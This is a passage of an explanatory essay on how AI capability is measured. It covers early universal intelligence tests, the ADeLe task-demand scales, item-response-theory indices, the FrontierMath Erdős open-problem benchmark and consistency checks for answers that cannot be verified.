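A research project in Valencia tried to turn the theory into a test that anyone or anything could take. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) lists those the project hoped to place on the same scale: people, animals, AI programs and, with a question mark, extraterrestrials. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of a simplified version on 20 people and one program.

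The player moves between coloured squares, three in the first exercise and nine in the last. Two other figures, Good and Evil, repeat a fixed pattern of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the squares it visits and Evil leaves negative ones. The player has to work out which figure is Good and where it will go next. The average reward ranges from −1 to 1, and a player who moves at random can expect 0.

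The 20 people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Good and Evil appeared to them as neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given them a hint that the program didn't get. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation and learns to choose the best action.

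Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. This difference could easily be due to chance, because with so few tests the true gap could be as large as about 0.09 in the program's favour or 0.05 in the people's. Both did worse as Good and Evil's pattern became more complex. The researchers estimated complexity by how far a computer could compress the pattern, and its correlation with reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. This is some evidence that a mathematical measure of complexity can track difficulty for both.

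The comparison somewhat favoured Q-learning. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for it, with 1,000 practice sessions for each, while the people were new to the game. The program also started each exercise with an empty table, whereas people can't forget the expectations they formed in the previous exercise.

Even so, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the test more than the conditions. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought a test that scored it level with university staff could not be measuring the real difference between them. They suspected that the weighting was at fault, because it favours very simple patterns and leaves hardly any room for rich interaction. They wanted future versions to give more weight to environments that react to players and let them build on earlier knowledge and interact with others.

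Their diagnosis is plausible, but it relies on a human norm. The researchers knew in advance what the result should be, and they rejected the test when it came out differently. Someone who trusted the definition could have concluded that people are no better than a simple program in very simple environments. Adding tasks that involve knowledge and social skill will probably put people ahead again, but it would also fit the test to the expected winner, as French's islanders could have done by giving more weight to feathers in their test of flight.

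### Rating what a task demands

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers on the 2011 experiment, later helped develop a method that starts with the task instead of the test taker. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five are for knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Levels run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more", and a guide describes each level with three examples. The set of questions annotated with these levels is called ADeLe.

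In a classic test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test taker has to say where Sally will look for the marble. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Covering 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks took almost 290,000 ratings, so they had GPT-4o apply the guide. To check its work, five people rated a sample and then agreed on joint ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the joint ratings at 0.86 on average.

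The ratings alone show a good deal about what the benchmarks measure. A set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a model's score on it mixes many abilities together. Several tests of reasoning about time contain hardly any questions where that reasoning is difficult, so a model's score on them can't show how well it handles harder problems of this kind.

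Next, the researchers gave the questions to 15 models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other and plotted the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which a curve fitted to these rates crosses 50%, as with METR's time horizon. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

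That figure is more stable than a percentage. Llama got 62% of the relevant questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the test's 699 hardest questions, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. Other models' results don't affect the ability figure either.

A profile of abilities can also explain a failure. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. To make actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model. The program estimates the model's chance of success from the question's 18 demand levels and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess.

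They measured the accuracy of these predictions by how often the program gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would do this half the time. The program did it 84% of the time on questions like those it was trained on, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entire benchmarks it had never seen. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions matched the 84%, but reached only 79% on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a powerful chip, compared with four seconds on a laptop for the small program.

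These predictions are the best argument for the method, because levels that described only human difficulty could not predict models' mistakes on tasks the program had never seen. Difficulty ratings written in human terms might have had little to do with what is difficult for machines. Rare words, for instance, did not make the AIQ benchmark's vocabulary questions harder for models.

But on new benchmarks, ADeLe's predictions lost the most accuracy for models that reason at length, the type on which later progress has largely depended. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is a shortage of hard questions, since the best models of the time still got many level-5 questions right. Although the scales have no upper limit, ADeLe can still have a ceiling effect, like any other test, because its supply of hard questions is limited. The first version also covers only text, and none of its scales would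 measure obstacles such as a model's inability to see the letters inside a token.

The choice of scales is partly based on humans. The researchers adapted a list of abilities from psychology and studies of animals, leaving out working memory and processing speed because they reveal little about machines. The scale for the amount of work uses the time a fully competent person would need, the same unit METR uses. The scales go some way towards the AI-specific tests that Sühr and colleagues called for, but they still divide up the mind much as psychologists do.

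### From demand levels to the world's population

As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale is also supposed to mean that a tenth as many people in the world could succeed at a task. By this rule, at least 10% of people could do tasks between levels 0 and 1, 1% to 10% could do those between levels 1 and 2, and so on. Nobody had checked whether this held, or whether a step meant the same on every scale.

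Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a team that also includes Hernández-Orallo, set out to check it. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which the number of people who succeed shrinks at each level. If B is 10, one person in 100 can answer a level 2 question, and one in 100,000 can answer a level 5 question. If B were 4 on another scale, one person in 1,024 could answer a level 5 question. A model at level 5 on both scales would look equally good at both, although it would rank much higher among people on the first.

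To estimate B, researchers need to know how many people in the world could answer each question, but no test has ever been given to a sample that represents the whole world. Romero and colleagues started with published results from a British health study, an open collection of reasoning tests, and school tests such as PISA and TIMSS. They gave a language model each question, a description of the people who took the test, and their success rate. They asked it to estimate the rate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for what people forget after leaving school.

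As a check, they had the language model predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's. With the best instructions, the errors were small and the order of difficulty mostly stayed the same. But everyone in those samples had taken the test, and the published school results come from pupils. Extending their results to the world means estimating how people such as an elderly farmer who never went to school would do, and the check included nobody like that. The highest levels are even less certain, because samples include hardly anyone with such rare abilities.

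Romero and colleagues report that, on the corrected scales, current AI models rank higher among people in knowledge than in other abilities. This agrees with the results of other tests and may well be right. However, this comparison of language models with people itself relies on language models to rate the difficulty of questions and estimate how people would do on them. If those models share an error about human ability, it would be hard to notice.

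They accept people as a reference and compare their unit to horsepower, which James Watt based on a familiar animal but which can also describe the power of a mill or a light bulb. The comparison is useful for explaining the purpose of a human unit. But engineers fixed the value of horsepower long ago and no longer measure horses to set it, whereas a level that means "one person in 100" would change whenever schools improved or the population aged.

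### Scales built from the results of models

Another approach needs neither people's scores nor anyone's rating of the questions. It applies item response theory to the models' results alone. In a common version, the expected score is

p = σ(a · (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question or benchmark, and the slope a is how sharply success rises with ability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula. Software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores, so unlike in METR's formula, nobody sets the difficulties in advance.

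A small example, with a set to 1, shows how this connects models that never took the same test:

| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model C | not tested | 88% | 4 |

If we set A's ability to 0, the easier benchmark has a difficulty of 0, because A gets half of it right. B gets 88% on the same benchmark, so its ability is 2, and it gets 50% on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. C gets 88% on the harder benchmark, so its ability is 4. We can compare A and C through B, and the formula predicts that C would get 98% on the easier benchmark.

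The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Developers stop using old benchmarks once new models get nearly everything right, so models from different years have few tests in common. The index can still track progress across these changes if enough models in between have been tested on both old and new benchmarks.

Its points don't measure a model's position among people, although they can look like IQs because recent models score well above 100. The predictions would stay the same if we added 10 to every ability and difficulty in the example, because θ − b wouldn't change, or if we doubled all these numbers and halved the slopes. The zero and the size of a point are therefore conventions, and a model with 150 points isn't 50% more capable than one with 100. Equal gains in points multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor,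 but they don't mean equal gains in useful work. A model can also be better at some kinds of task than others, which a single score doesn't show.

The scale also depends on which models and benchmarks are included. Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods work for people because human samples change slowly, whereas results for AI can shift whenever new models are added. Insa Cabrera had objected to the idea of a machine IQ on similar grounds, arguing that AI systems have no species and no homogeneous sample from which to calculate an average. Adding models would change the estimates only a little if the formula fitted perfectly. But the order of difficulty of the old questions may be different for a new type of model, and then no single list of difficulties fits both types.

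Ratings like ADeLe's can also be used to predict success on a new question. Ordinary item response theory can't do this, because researchers learn how difficult a question is only after several models have tried it. Model-based scales still depend on questions that people wrote and answer keys that people approved. They can show that one model is ahead of another, but someone has to look at the benchmarks to see what it does better.

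### Open problems in mathematics

A mathematical proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who wrote it, so researchers can mark it without comparing the writer with anyone. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses this approach with 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised them, and Thomas Bloom chose them from the 652 unsolved problems on his website, which collects Erdős's problems.

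A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Software then checks that the proof addresses the exact statement, makes no hidden assumptions, and follows the rules at every step. A false conjecture is as good a test as a true one, because the model can disprove it. A model also cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved when its training ended.

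Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Their zeros are a floor effect, so they can't show which of the four is best at mathematics or how close any of them came to a solution.

Astra also solved a third conjecture in this run, at a cost of $405. Its price was not yet public, so it had a larger budget than intended, and the researchers did not count this solution. In further attempts with higher limits, Astra raised its total to five. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts, so both budget and luck affect the score.

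The problem that cost $405 was probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. At 18, he asked how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

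Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it is not any model's score. The solutions also make the set less useful for comparing future models, which may have seen the proofs in training. Epoch AI would then have to compare those models on the remaining 51 conjectures.

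People choose the problems on the test. Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement", and seven of the problems concern one type of number set that he and Erdős both liked. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Whether a problem is "open" also depends on people, since it means that every mathematician who tried it has failed. This is a pooled result, like the team results on Epoch AI's other problems, but the number of participants is unknown. It is a weak standard if few people tried. Bloom notes that many Erdős problems solved by AI had been obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques, so he chose mostly problems that have received a lot of attention.

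### Why few fields have such problems

Even in mathematics, many problems don't suit this format. Someone must first be able to state the conjecture with the definitions in Lean's library, and the proof may rely on results that nobody has yet written in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case where an AI system's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem grew to 1.2 million lines of code. A model might find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it. That would be a failure of performance, in the linguists' sense, and not necessarily of competence.

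Some other test makers avoid formal proofs by choosing problems whose answer is an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems require a general proof and have no such object. Even when a problem does call for an object, the object may not exist, and Epoch AI estimated that 10% to 40% of the problems in an earlier set of this kind are unsolvable. In the second round of a project called First Proof, 30 experts, rather than a program, refereed 39 submissions. Experts would have to repeat this work for every new AI system.

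Quick and certain checks are even rarer outside mathematics. A program can test whether software gives the right output on many inputs, but a proposed cancer drug needs years of trials, and no experiment will settle what caused the fall of Rome. Solving a stated problem is also only part of a researcher's job. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder.

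### Checking answers that nobody can verify

Researchers can sometimes find errors in answers without knowing the right ones, by checking whether the answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that people will land on Mars by 2040 and a 30% chance that they will do so by 2045. Any landing by 2040 is also a landing by 2045, so the second probability can't be lower than the first, and at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

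A consistency check can also show the minimum size of an error. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. If a model answers 60% and 55% when a researcher asks about each separately, the total is 15 percentage points too high, so one of the answers must be off by at least 7.5 points. A gambler who trusted both figures would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and 55 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, and would lose 15 cents either way.

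The same approach works for a chess program that plays better than any person. In a position where neither side can castle any more, swapping left and right on the board changes nothing about the game. If the program rates the original position as winning and its mirror image as lost, at least one rating is wrong, even if no grandmaster can tell which.

Consistency checks need no human baseline and don't become too easy when models overtake people, but someone still has to know which answers should agree. The rules settle this in chess, and logic settles it for probabilities, but other areas require judgement. A researcher might change a defendant's name in a court case and expect a model to recommend the same sentence, because most people think a name should make no difference. But people disagree about whether the defendant's age should matter.

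Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question about the future will never contradict itself on the Mars question or on an event and its opposite, but its forecasts will be useless. Consistency checks test reliability, not validity. Researchers also cannot rank models by counting contradictions, because a model that firmly holds a single mistaken belief may contradict itself less often than one that is usually right but wavers.
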